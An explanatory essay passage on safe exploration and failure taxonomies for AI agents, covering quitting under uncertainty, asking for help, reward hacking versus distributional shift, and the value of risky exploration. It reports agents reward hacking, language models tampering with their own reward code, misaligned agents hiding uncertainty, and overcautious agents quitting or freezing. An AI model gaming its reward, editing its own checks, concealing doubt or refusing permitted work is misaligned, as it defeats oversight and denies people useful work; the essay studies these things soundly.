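An agent that notices a risk also has to be willing to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. In these tasks, the user means no harm but leaves out important information, and the simulator creates situations where a careless agent is likely to fail. One task was to withdraw a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note.

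Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second said only that the agent could quit at any time. The third said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information to act safely, or didn't know enough to judge the consequences. To keep the test fair, a researcher who didn't know about ToolEmu wrote the safety instructions. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

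The option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares the baseline with the detailed instructions for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
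| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The averages combine two different groups. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, but most of them rarely quit. Caution therefore reduces helpfulness by more than the average of 0.03 in models that follow the instructions, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness.

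Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which fits a baseline helpfulness of about 1 out of 3. But ToolEmu's tasks are full of hazards, so the experiment can't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary, harmless work. It also tests missing information more than unfamiliarity, since a model may already have learned that emptying a bank account is risky, whereas Alice's robot has learned nothing about lava.

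### Slow helpers, too many questions and unwilling agents

In the theory, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A real helper may take minutes to answer, and Plaut wants the agent to do nothing or follow a safe fallback while it waits. This works for a robot that can stop in front of lava, but not for a speeding car or a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

There may also be too few people to help. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that each make one decision per second and ask for help with one decision in a thousand. Its staff would receive an average of one question per second, and the first snow of winter could make every robot in a city ask at once. Plaut replies that constant supervision would need even more people, and that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. But Plaut concedes that commercial pressure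 may lead companies to deploy unsupervised agents anyway, which is a reason to study agents that can be cautious without help.

An agent could avoid most mistakes by asking about everything, so a fair test has to penalise needless questions. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* (2026) does this for coding agents whose instructions have gaps. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that address a real gap and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. If an agent asks ten questions about a task with eight gaps, and four of the questions each address a different gap, the shares are 0.4 and 0.5 and the score is 0.44. An agent that covers all eight gaps with 80 questions scores only 0.18, and one that asks nothing scores 0. *Hil-bench* reports that leading coding agents do well with complete instructions but far worse when something is missing, and attributes this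 to poor judgement about when to ask, not to a lack of skill.

The hardest case is an agent with the wrong goals, which Plaut accepts would probably hide its uncertainty. Plaut doesn't offer the approach as a way to catch such an agent after deployment. The aim is to train agents that are unsure of their own objective, so that asking serves their interests. Suppose the coffee robot thinks it equally likely that breaking the vase carries a penalty of 10 or none. A detour carries a penalty of 4, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. Breaking the vase has an average penalty of 5. Asking has an average penalty of 3, because the robot takes the detour only if the vase matters, so the robot asks. If it were certain that the vase didn't matter, it would expect no penalty for breaking it and have no reason to ask.

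An agent has an incentive to ask for help only while it is uncertain, so training has to make it uncertain about things the designer never thought of. An agent that asked about every doubtful case in training may have learned to ask whenever it is unsure, or to ask only about the kinds of doubt that its trainers rewarded. Both rules produce the same questions in training, and they may first differ when the agent meets something unfamiliar, such as lava.

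## How this failure differs from reward hacking and distributional shift

After her robot drives into lava, Alice could add a lava penalty to its reward function, put lava on the training field, or make the robot stop on ground it doesn't recognise. Each repair suits a different fault. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify such faults, and these don't all put the lava case in the same category.

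### Wrong objectives and missing experience

Amodei and colleagues group accidents by where the design process went wrong. In the first group, which includes negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer wrote the wrong objective, so the agent would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the second, which includes unsafe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the agent behaves badly because too little data, or a model too simple for the task, has left it with incorrect beliefs. In an intermediate group, the designer can judge any single situation but can't practically judge many, so the agent extrapolates badly from a few judgements.

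Alice's robot could belong to any of these groups. Suppose her reward function ignores lava, and lava ruins the robot's wheels but still lets it reach the target. Even a robot that knew this would take the short cut across the lava, so the objective is wrong. Now suppose she included a penalty of −100 for lava but trained the robot on a field without any. The objective is right, but the robot fails because it has no experience of lava. Finally, suppose the robot learns its reward from Alice's ratings of sample situations. She would have rated lava correctly, but none of the samples included it.

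Leike and colleagues score each agent with a function hidden from it. If that function matches the reward the agent receives, they call the task a *robustness problem*, and if the two differ, a *specification problem*. Side effects and reward hacking are specification problems, while distributional shift and unsafe exploration are robustness problems. When Alice's robot enters the lava, the failure is a robustness problem if she included the lava penalty in its reward and a specification problem if she forgot it, even if the robot takes the same path in both cases.

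The lava world in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) is a robustness problem. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Stepping into lava brings a penalty and ends the episode. The researchers trained two standard agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, an improved DQN, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly with the help of value estimates. They discarded the worst quarter of the training runs and tested the agents with the bridge moved by one cell. They report that an agent that had learned to avoid lava in training ran straight into it on the new map.

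An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would have scored 40, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. These averages don't show how often the agents entered the lava, because the agents sometimes bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, which scores −100 without any contact with lava. But both agents had trained beside lava under a reward function that penalised it, and this training did not prepare them for a slightly different map.

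Leike and colleagues think specification problems deserve higher priority than robustness problems, because an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to overcome robustness problems but not to correct a faulty reward. Their results show that an agent can do a lot of harm while it learns to overcome a robustness problem. In another of their worlds, a robot must cross an island without touching the water, which breaks it. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, whereas a real robot would break the first time.

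### A boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

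DeepMind (2020) explains this as a fault of *reward shaping*, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can make learning easier, but here it changed which policy was best, so that circling earned more reward than finishing the race. The boat had hit the same targets many times and had plenty of data on their value, so more training could only have made it better at circling.

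Leike and colleagues rebuilt the problem on a small grid, where a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square clockwise. A function hidden from the agent measures progress around the track. Rainbow and A2C both learned to step back and forth on one arrow, collecting high reward without completing the race.

### Three tests

Suppose a designer relabels the agent's training records with the intended reward instead of the designed one, then trains it again. The boat would stop circling because circling the lagoon would no longer earn reward, although a boat that had never finished a race might not have learned what to do instead. Alice's robot would still drive into the lava. The two reward functions agree on grass, dirt and the target, so relabelling would change none of its records and it would learn the same policy. A robot that recognises lava and plans with the intended reward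 function itself could avoid it.

The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a reason to hold an agent's training experience fixed. Once the agent has stopped learning, its behaviour depends on the rewards it received in training and how it generalises from them, so a penalty it never received has no effect. The essay separates failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead a learning program to one rule when several fit the data.

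Another test compares the designed reward the agent predicted with the designed reward it then receives. A reward hacker typically gets the high reward it predicted, while an agent that overestimates a state gets less. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this comparison for Atari games. They averaged the agent's highest estimate over 125,000 steps of play, then ran the finished policy and measured the discounted reward it earned from the states it visited. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise define overestimation as a value above what the agent's current policy would earn, so an estimate can be too high even if a better player could achieve it.

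Whether Alice's robot overestimates its reward depends on whether the lava destroys it. With a predicted reward of −1.5 for the lava square, the robot values the direct route at −1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.5. If the lava destroys it, it never collects the 10 for reaching the target, so it ends up 9 points short of its prediction even if the reward function also returns −1.5 for lava. If the square is instead a flower bed that Alice forgot to mention, the robot crosses it, reaches the target and receives exactly 7.5, so it does harm without overestimating anything. Similarly, a Lavaland robot that can cross lava and carry on may predict its designed reward perfectly, which is why "negative side effect" suits that case.

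The comparison needs an average over many runs, because an agent with a correct estimate can still be unlucky. It also needs to cover the alternatives since, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an agent that overestimates every option by the same amount makes the same choices as one with accurate values. If the robot adds 3 to the value of both the lava route and the detour, it still chooses the same route.

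The remaining test asks whether the failure would occur if deployment matched training exactly. This requires a definition of a match. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change:

- the starting state, including the layout of the scene
- the way sensors turn a state into an observation
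- the hardware or software that carries out the policy
- the effects of actions
- the rule that assigns rewards

They count a change as distributional shift only if at least one of these differs. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule cause no shift, even though the scene looks different at every step, but a new rule that moves them two cells per step does cause a shift.

By this definition, lava in a new field is a shift, because the layout has changed. An unvisited corner of the old field is only a gap in the data, even if the trained policy leads the agent there. Other researchers define shift as a mismatch between the data an agent learned from and the data it later encounters, which would include the corner. The test here uses the narrower definition. It holds the environment fixed but doesn't require the agent to repeat its training paths.

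### The tests applied to five cases

In the table, Alice's robot learns only from experience, and lava destroys it. The vase robot broke vases during training, and its designed reward ignores the damage. The untried door has a pit behind it, and the reward function correctly penalises falling in. The classifier is a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and now receives noisy ones.

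| Case | Still happens with the intended reward and the same experience? | Designed reward received, compared with the prediction | Happens if deployment matches training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava robot | Yes | Much lower | No |
| Boat circling for points | No | About the same | Yes |
| Robot breaking a known vase | No | About the same | Yes |
| Untried door in an unchanged building | Yes | Lower | Yes |
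| Classifier facing noisy input | Yes | Lower, if its confidence counts as a prediction | No |

The tests give the same answers for the boat and the vase robot, so they don't separate reward hacking from a negative side effect. To tell them apart, a designer has to ask whether the agent did its job. The vase robot still moves its box across the room, whereas the boat abandons the race.

The tests also don't measure how bad the result is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points: the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second is usually far lower because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. If these values are 100 and 0, a broken vase might lower the total to 99.99, which is harmful but far from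 catastrophic. An agent that undid most of what people had built would lower it to near 0. On this scale, the loss of Alice's robot would also be minor, even if it is permanent.

Distributional shift is a change in the agent's surroundings, and overestimation is an error in the agent's response, so one accident can involve both. Amodei and colleagues report seeing speech recognisers that made many errors on noisy recordings and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. A recogniser that is 95% confident and 60% accurate resembles an agent that predicts 95 points and receives 60. But a recogniser only outputs labels and doesn't estimate future rewards. Its mistake becomes dangerous when another system acts on it, as when Alice's classifier labels lava as dirt and her robot plans a route over it.

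Noise changes how sensors turn states into observations. Wibowo and colleagues found no tests of agents under this kind of change in the studies they selected for their survey. They also found that the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, so success in a lava world with a moved bridge is weak evidence of success with a dirty camera.

The untried door is the only case in the table that combines an unseen state with an unchanged environment. If the door still has its optimistic starting value when the last training updates lower the alternative's value below that, the finished policy opens the door on its first day of deployment. The cactus experiment also has both features, because the cacti were in the room throughout training and only the penalty for watering them was hidden.

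### Where the categories overlap

Distributional shift does not always cause harm. If Alice's robot moves to a field with more dirt and less grass, everything it learned still applies. A shift can also be invisible to an agent at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the image, so the agent still appears to start on the left 70% of the time. A detector that monitors only the images would detect nothing unusual until the agent moved and the picture changed in the wrong direction.

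The categories are hardest to separate when the reward comes from a neural network. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the language model begins to write text unlike anything in those comparisons. They called a response *unsupported* if it contained a token (a word or part of a word) that a model of the comparison data predicted would not occur at that point.

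A stronger model, standing in for human judges, compared each new response with the original language model's response to the same prompt. The reward model picked the better response in 75.91% of pairs when the new response was supported, but in only 58.10% when it was not, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so the language model produced more and more text that the reward model judged less accurately.

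By these tests, the language model is reward hacking, as the boat was, while the reward model's failure is closer to the lava robot's. If human judgements replaced the reward model's scores, a bad response would lose its high score, and training would no longer reward the language model for writing it. The language model also receives the score it was trained to expect, and all this happens during training, without any change of environment. The reward model, however, has overestimated how much people would like an unfamiliar response, and the responses it now scores differ from those it learned from.

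Dai and colleagues' method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward available in one step. It leaves the learning rule for supported tokens unchanged. The assigned value is the pessimistic counterpart of Q_max, the optimistic starting value. In their experiments, the method prevented this kind of reward hacking better than the alternatives. But it can't correct errors on familiar text, and the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs. It also wouldn't have stopped the boat, which had visited its lagoon many times.

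### Whether the labels matter

Researchers who use separate labels for these failures argue that the remedies differ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking by their remedies. Designers have to change a flawed reward, but they usually have to repair the simulated world if an agent exploits a bug or escapes through a gap in it. The boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

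Fixing one fault can also make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how its actions affect the world. Improving that model should reduce clumsy mistakes, but if the agent's reward model is biased, the agent will also pursue the wrong goal more competently. A better model of the terrain would help Alice's robot avoid lava if its reward model gave lava a low reward, but would help it reach the lava sooner if the reward model misclassified lava as the target.

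The opposing view is that these are all failures of generalisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses reward hacking as a statistical problem. Developers fit a reward model to one distribution of responses, and optimisation then produces another, so good accuracy on the first doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as distribution shift, in which optimisation moves towards regions where the preference data barely constrain the reward. A value network with no lava in its training data fails in much the same way.

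Even the boat example can fit this account, because the designers generalised badly even though the agent had all the data it needed. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score meant a well-run race. That is a fair assumption about people, since most try to finish, but it failed for an agent rewarded only for points.

This shared explanation is convincing for learned reward models, and the success of Dai and colleagues' method supports it. It is less helpful for choosing a repair, because "more data" could mean more experience for the agent or more information about what people want. The boat needed more information about what people wanted, and more experience would not have helped it. A robot already programmed with a correct lava penalty needs experience of lava, or a way to manage without that experience.

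### Cases the tests leave undecided

Sometimes behaviour alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Suppose a language model gives a burglar competent advice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that such answers come from poor generalisation, not a faulty reward. But *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that raters may have had instructions to reward whatever seemed most helpful, in which case harmful answers could have earned high reward in training. Since the advice would be the same either way, an investigator would need the training records to apply the reward-replacement test, and outsiders seldom have them.

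Other failures have two causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes language models trained in environments where they could earn reward by small tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of these models later tampered with their own code to change their reward function. The training reward was wrong, and the models also extended what they had learned to a new situation. Either a corrected reward or better generalisation might have prevented the tampering, so a single label would leave out one of the causes.

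The reward-replacement test also assumes that the intended reward exists for every state. If Alice has never thought about whether her robot may drive through a shallow pond, there may be no intended reward to replace the designed one with until somebody asks her.

The matched-deployment test has no clear meaning for an agent that never stops learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a small world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce. The agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate deployment. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to slow down.

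The reward function was correct, so replacing it would change nothing, and the agent earned less reward than its earlier success suggested it would. Whether distributional shift occurred depends on the definition. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, there was no shift because the rules of the world never changed. Shah and colleagues count all past experience as training data at each moment, so by their definition the agent caused a shift when it created an almost treeless world it had not encountered before. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut down the last one, and nothing it learned afterwards could restore them.

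## How much risk exploration is worth

If Alice's robot reached a patch of red ground that could be clay or lava, it would drive in under R-MAX and stay out under a worst-case planner. Neither algorithm has data on red ground, so each relies on a *default*, the value an agent assigns to a state until it has evidence. Whether a default is too high or too low depends on what the robot could gain by visiting the state, what it could lose, and how likely the loss is.

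### The break-even risk

Suppose the patch, if safe, gives the robot a shorter route worth g points in each of T later periods. With probability p it is lava, and the robot loses L points and gains nothing. Staying out is worth 0. On average, exploring pays when

(1 − p) · g · T > p · L

or, solved for p, when p is below gT / (gT + L). With g = 1, T = 1,000 and L = 100,000, the threshold is 1,000 / 101,000, or about 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, the visit is worth 995 − 500 = 495 points. At 2%, it is worth 980 − 2,000 = −1,020.

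An optimistic default of 1,000 is therefore correct only if the patch is certain to be safe, and a pessimistic default of −100,000 is correct only if it is certain to be lava. Any value in between is a guess at p. The table shows how the threshold changes when g stays at 1.

| Situation | T | L | Explore if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.99% |
| Robot near the end of its service | 100 | 100,000 | 0.10% |
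| Long service ahead | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% |
| Damage that a mechanic can repair | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| Fire that spreads to a town | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |

A longer horizon favours exploring because the robot can use what it learns for longer. Raising the discount factor, γ, has a similar effect. A reward of one point per period forever is worth 10 points when γ = 0.9 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. A designer who picks γ to make training stable is therefore also choosing how much risk the robot will take.

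But an irreversible loss usually grows with the horizon too. Suppose the robot already earns 4 points per period, and lava would end those earnings and also cost Alice 100,000. With 1,000 periods left, the threshold is 1,000 / 105,000, or 0.95%. As T grows, the threshold rises towards 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, whereas it would rise towards 100% if L were fixed.

Alice may not know L. If she thinks the loss is 10,000 with 90% probability and 10 million with 10%, the more likely figure alone gives a threshold of 9.1%. The average loss is 1,009,000, almost entirely because of the less likely figure, and it gives a threshold of 0.1%. If losses have no limit, the average can be infinite, as in Liaw and Plaut's proof about agents that try everything once. Liaw and Plaut cap gains but not losses because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. Where very large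 gains are possible, the same calculation justifies more risk. A 1% chance that the shortcut is worth 1,000 points per period instead of 1 raises the original threshold from 1% to 9.9%.

Alice can also estimate a risk without knowing what the danger is. *Unintended Consequences*, a 2026 paper on how agents revise causal models, describes an agent that estimates how likely it is to meet something inexplicable, and how good or bad that would be, without being able to describe the world afterwards. Such an agent could apply the break-even formula to dangers it has no concept of, though its estimates of p and L would be rough.

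Besides driving in or staying out, the robot can often gather information first. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a person who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book. Suppose p is 2%, so that driving in loses 1,020 points on average. Suppose also that taking a thermometer reading loses 50 points, and that the thermometer detects lava 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. A robot that drives in only after a cool reading gains 980 − 200 − 50 = 730 points on average, where the 200 is the average loss from undetected lava and the 50 is for the reading.

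### When staying put is also risky

The formula gives staying out a value of 0, which assumes that the familiar option is safe. If the robot's battery is failing and the known route carries a 5% risk of the same 100,000-point loss, exploring is worthwhile up to a risk of 5.9%. If the known route is certain to end in that loss, exploring is worthwhile at any risk below 100%.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) derives this pattern from the ordinary Bellman equation, with linear rewards and a catastrophe the agent can't leave. Near the catastrophe, an agent whose position tends to improve should accept smaller gains to avoid a large fall, but one whose position is declining may do best to gamble, because the safe action only delays ruin. Risk aversion can also favour exploration. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) proves that when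 the status quo is uncertain, a risk-averse decision-maker values resolving that uncertainty more than a risk-neutral one does, because exploring insures against committing to a bad status quo.

### Why regret guarantees do not settle the question

Defenders of optimism can cite theorems that limit an agent's *regret*, the expected reward it gives up by not following the best policy from the start. Researchers call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

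For Markov decision processes, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a lower bound on regret proportional to √(S · A · d · m). S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of steps, and d is the *diameter*, the longest average time an agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. Ignoring constants, with 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 25, the bound is 100,000 over a million steps, or 0.1 per step, and falls to 0.01 per step over 100 million steps. If one state is a lava pit with no way out, the diameter is infinite and no such guarantee is possible.

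*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that traps rule out low regret even when the agent has only a few possible environments to tell apart. Most known guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. Plaut and colleagues point out that other guarantees measure an agent only against what is still possible after its mistakes. All of these approaches leave out L, the loss from the irreversible mistake.

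*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proposes a compromise in which an agent's resets are counted as well as its regret. L then becomes the loss from a reset. In a simulator L is close to zero, so almost any p is acceptable, while on Alice's field L is the price of a robot.

### Giving new states the average value

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a default value for unfamiliar states that looks neutral. Their agent starts with a list of known states. When it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it assigns that state the average value of the known ones and adds it to the list. The researchers choose the average because the agent knows nothing about the new state, and they compare the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet.

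The average is an optimistic value for an unknown state. Zhu and colleagues' learning algorithm requires estimates that are never below the true values, so they assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state (the "homeland condition"). If the known states are worth 2, 4 and 6, an unknown state may be worth 3.8 or nothing, but not 5. They prove that multiplying the average by any factor below 1 can break the algorithm's guarantee. In this example, a 10% reduction would break it by valuing the 3.8 state at 3.6. The agent also adds a bonus to every untried action, equal to the number of steps in an episode. If the reward for each step is at most 1, the bonus is as large as the most reward the agent could get in a whole episode, so it explores optimistically.

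The agent can risk entering bad states because every episode restarts at the same known state. In an episode of 10 steps, a bad state loses it at most 10 points. The proof also assumes that any action in any state can lead to any other state with at least some minimum probability. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a guarantee that holds 97% of the time, that minimum is 0.46%. If one of the states is lava, the agent has at least a 4.5% chance of entering it in every episode, however cautious its policy is.

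Under these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for algorithms that know every state in advance. The result is useful for a game that restarts, but Alice can't use it to decide what value to give red ground, because her robot doesn't restart and can avoid the patch.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents in environments without resets. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in a given class, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This condition is weaker than low regret, because an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit. The paper's class contains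 every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including ones whose rules change without warning.

The theorem has one further condition, called No Heaven: in the true environment, the agent can't get close to the maximum reward for ever. Under these conditions, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if there is no recurring, recognisable situation in which the agent could cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the researchers' term, incapacitated.

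For the proof, suppose the agent drives onto red ground 50 times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the 51st attempt, and after that gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the 51st attempt falls short of the optimum in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying forever. If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is 0.005%. An agent using the break-even calculation would stop once further attempts seemed too unlikely to bring a reward, but an agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't.

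Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. They note that existing agents with either kind of guarantee try everything even if the No Heaven condition fails. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough would fly, and being troubled that there was no safe way to find out.

The theorem gives no time limit, and attempts can become so rare that a real machine would wear out first. It also applies only to agents whose guarantee covers the whole class of worlds. If Alice can rule out every world in which ground at 1,000 degrees is good for robots, her robot doesn't need to keep checking. Incapacity may also be harmless. The researchers point out that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, although they think the word fits an advanced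 agent in the real world.

### Agents that weigh the odds

A Bayesian agent, which averages over possible worlds according to its beliefs, can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½ and the other gives either 0 or 1. The agent assigns a 25% probability to the uncertain action giving 1 from the start, 25% to it switching from 0 to 1 later, and 50% to it always giving 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and values scaled between 0 and 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the switch is still to come drops to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring and takes the certain ½.

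In an online discussion of the paper, Wei Dai asked why the researchers didn't simply recommend Bayesian agents. The reply was that little can be said in general about how much such an agent will explore, since that depends on its prior.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a prior can keep an agent from ever exploring. For any computable policy, however poor, the agent can be given a strong initial belief that departing from it leads to zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. While the agent follows the policy, nothing it observes can count against that belief. If the prior is built to hold the agent to any policy worth more than 0.1, the agent keeps a 91% belief that departing leads to zero reward, so it values any departure at no more than 0.091. It will then stay with a policy worth 0.2 forever, even if another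 would earn close to 1.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events by considering an imaginary world in which all reward stops once the event occurs. The same pessimism that keeps a robot out of lava can therefore also keep it in a bad routine, and the robot can't tell from its own experience which has happened. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring.

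### Whether unknown changes are usually bad

One argument for exploring little by default doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Amodei and colleagues suggest that people's surroundings are already fairly good by those people's standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that where people have been living and working, an agent is more likely to spoil what they want by acting than by doing nothing.

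Marklund and colleagues formalize the argument. In their example, the state of the world is a point on a 48-by-48 grid, with one spot that people want to reach and another they want to avoid. People have already moved the world towards the good spot and are still doing so. Letting them continue is worth about 7.8, while a course of events unrelated to their wishes is worth 0. The example assumes that people improve things, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. Marklund and colleagues accept that the gap could reverse if human activity tended to make matters worse, though they call such cases contrived.

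About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the world as it is now, and 3.7 from future improvements. Nearly half of what a reckless agent would destroy is therefore change that hasn't happened yet, so the argument is a stronger reason to leave people free to change things than to keep everything as it is.

It also suggests a limit on L. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Minecraft, a video game in which players build cities out of blocks. A random arrangement of a billion blocks is almost certain not to contain a park or fine building, and just as unlikely to contain what the designer most detests, such as a city of giant spiders. A random change would destroy what people have built, which is terrible but far better than the worst possible outcome. A planner that assumes the worst possible outcome is therefore too pessimistic, even if the argument is right.

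The argument is strongest for actions that rearrange things people care about. Driving onto red ground mainly reveals what was already there, and nobody has arranged anything at the bottom of a crater on Mars. An exploring agent also doesn't have to act at random. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot used the state of a room to infer what a person wanted. It inferred that an intact vase mattered because the person had evidently walked around it. When the vase was far from any route the person would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. Simple penalties for changing things protected the vase in both cases, so a general penalty was more useful when the room held no evidence about the vase.

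### What permanent caution gives up

Those simple penalties failed in another of the rooms, where a toy train stopped unless someone gave it a new battery and the robot was rewarded only for reaching a door. Both penalty methods tested counted using up a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a more general version of the problem. In a chaotic environment, any action makes the future differ from what would have happened otherwise, so every action is penalized and the agent does nothing. Weakening the penalty until the agent acts can allow real harm.

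In the break-even example, a robot that refuses a 0.1% risk gives up 999 − 100 = 899 points on average. If it refuses 50 such patches, it gives up about 45,000 points, nearly half the loss from a wreck, and this won't appear in any accident report. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this "exploration paralysis" and attributes it to uncertainty penalties that are too high relative to the value of the information, or to planners that look only a short way ahead. Its suggested remedies include an explicit reward for information and better calibrated penalties.

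A designer could instead forbid only the worst acts outright. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that an agent loses very little by never exploring extremely harmful acts, because those acts are so unlikely to be the best choice. Barrington's model rounds a small enough expected violation down to zero so that tiny risks don't stop the agent from acting. This approach suits harms that a designer can name, such as killing people, but a designer who never thought of lava can't forbid driving into it. Banning everything unfamiliar would again leave the agent unable to act.

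### Evidence that would fix the default

To set a default for a particular domain, Alice needs a record of how often first visits to states have gone badly. If 300 first visits have all been harmless, she can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, which is roughly the threshold in the original case. The past visits have to resemble the next one, since 300 harmless visits to new lawns are no evidence about red ground. Alice has to judge which states are alike, because she can't determine that from the count.

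She also needs to know whether anyone can undo the damage, how much that would cost, and how many machines would share what one of them learns. If 100 robots use the same map, one robot's discovery is worth 100 × 1,000 points, and the threshold for sending it rises from 1% to 50%. If all 100 drive in at once, she could lose 100 robots instead of one, and the threshold returns to 1%.

For the largest losses, counting visits is impractical. With L at a billion, the threshold is one in a million, and Alice would need about three million harmless first visits to be 95% confident of meeting it. She would instead have to rely on knowing how the danger works, for example that ground hot enough to melt a robot also gives off heat that a thermometer can detect from a distance.

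## Whether broader training removes the problem

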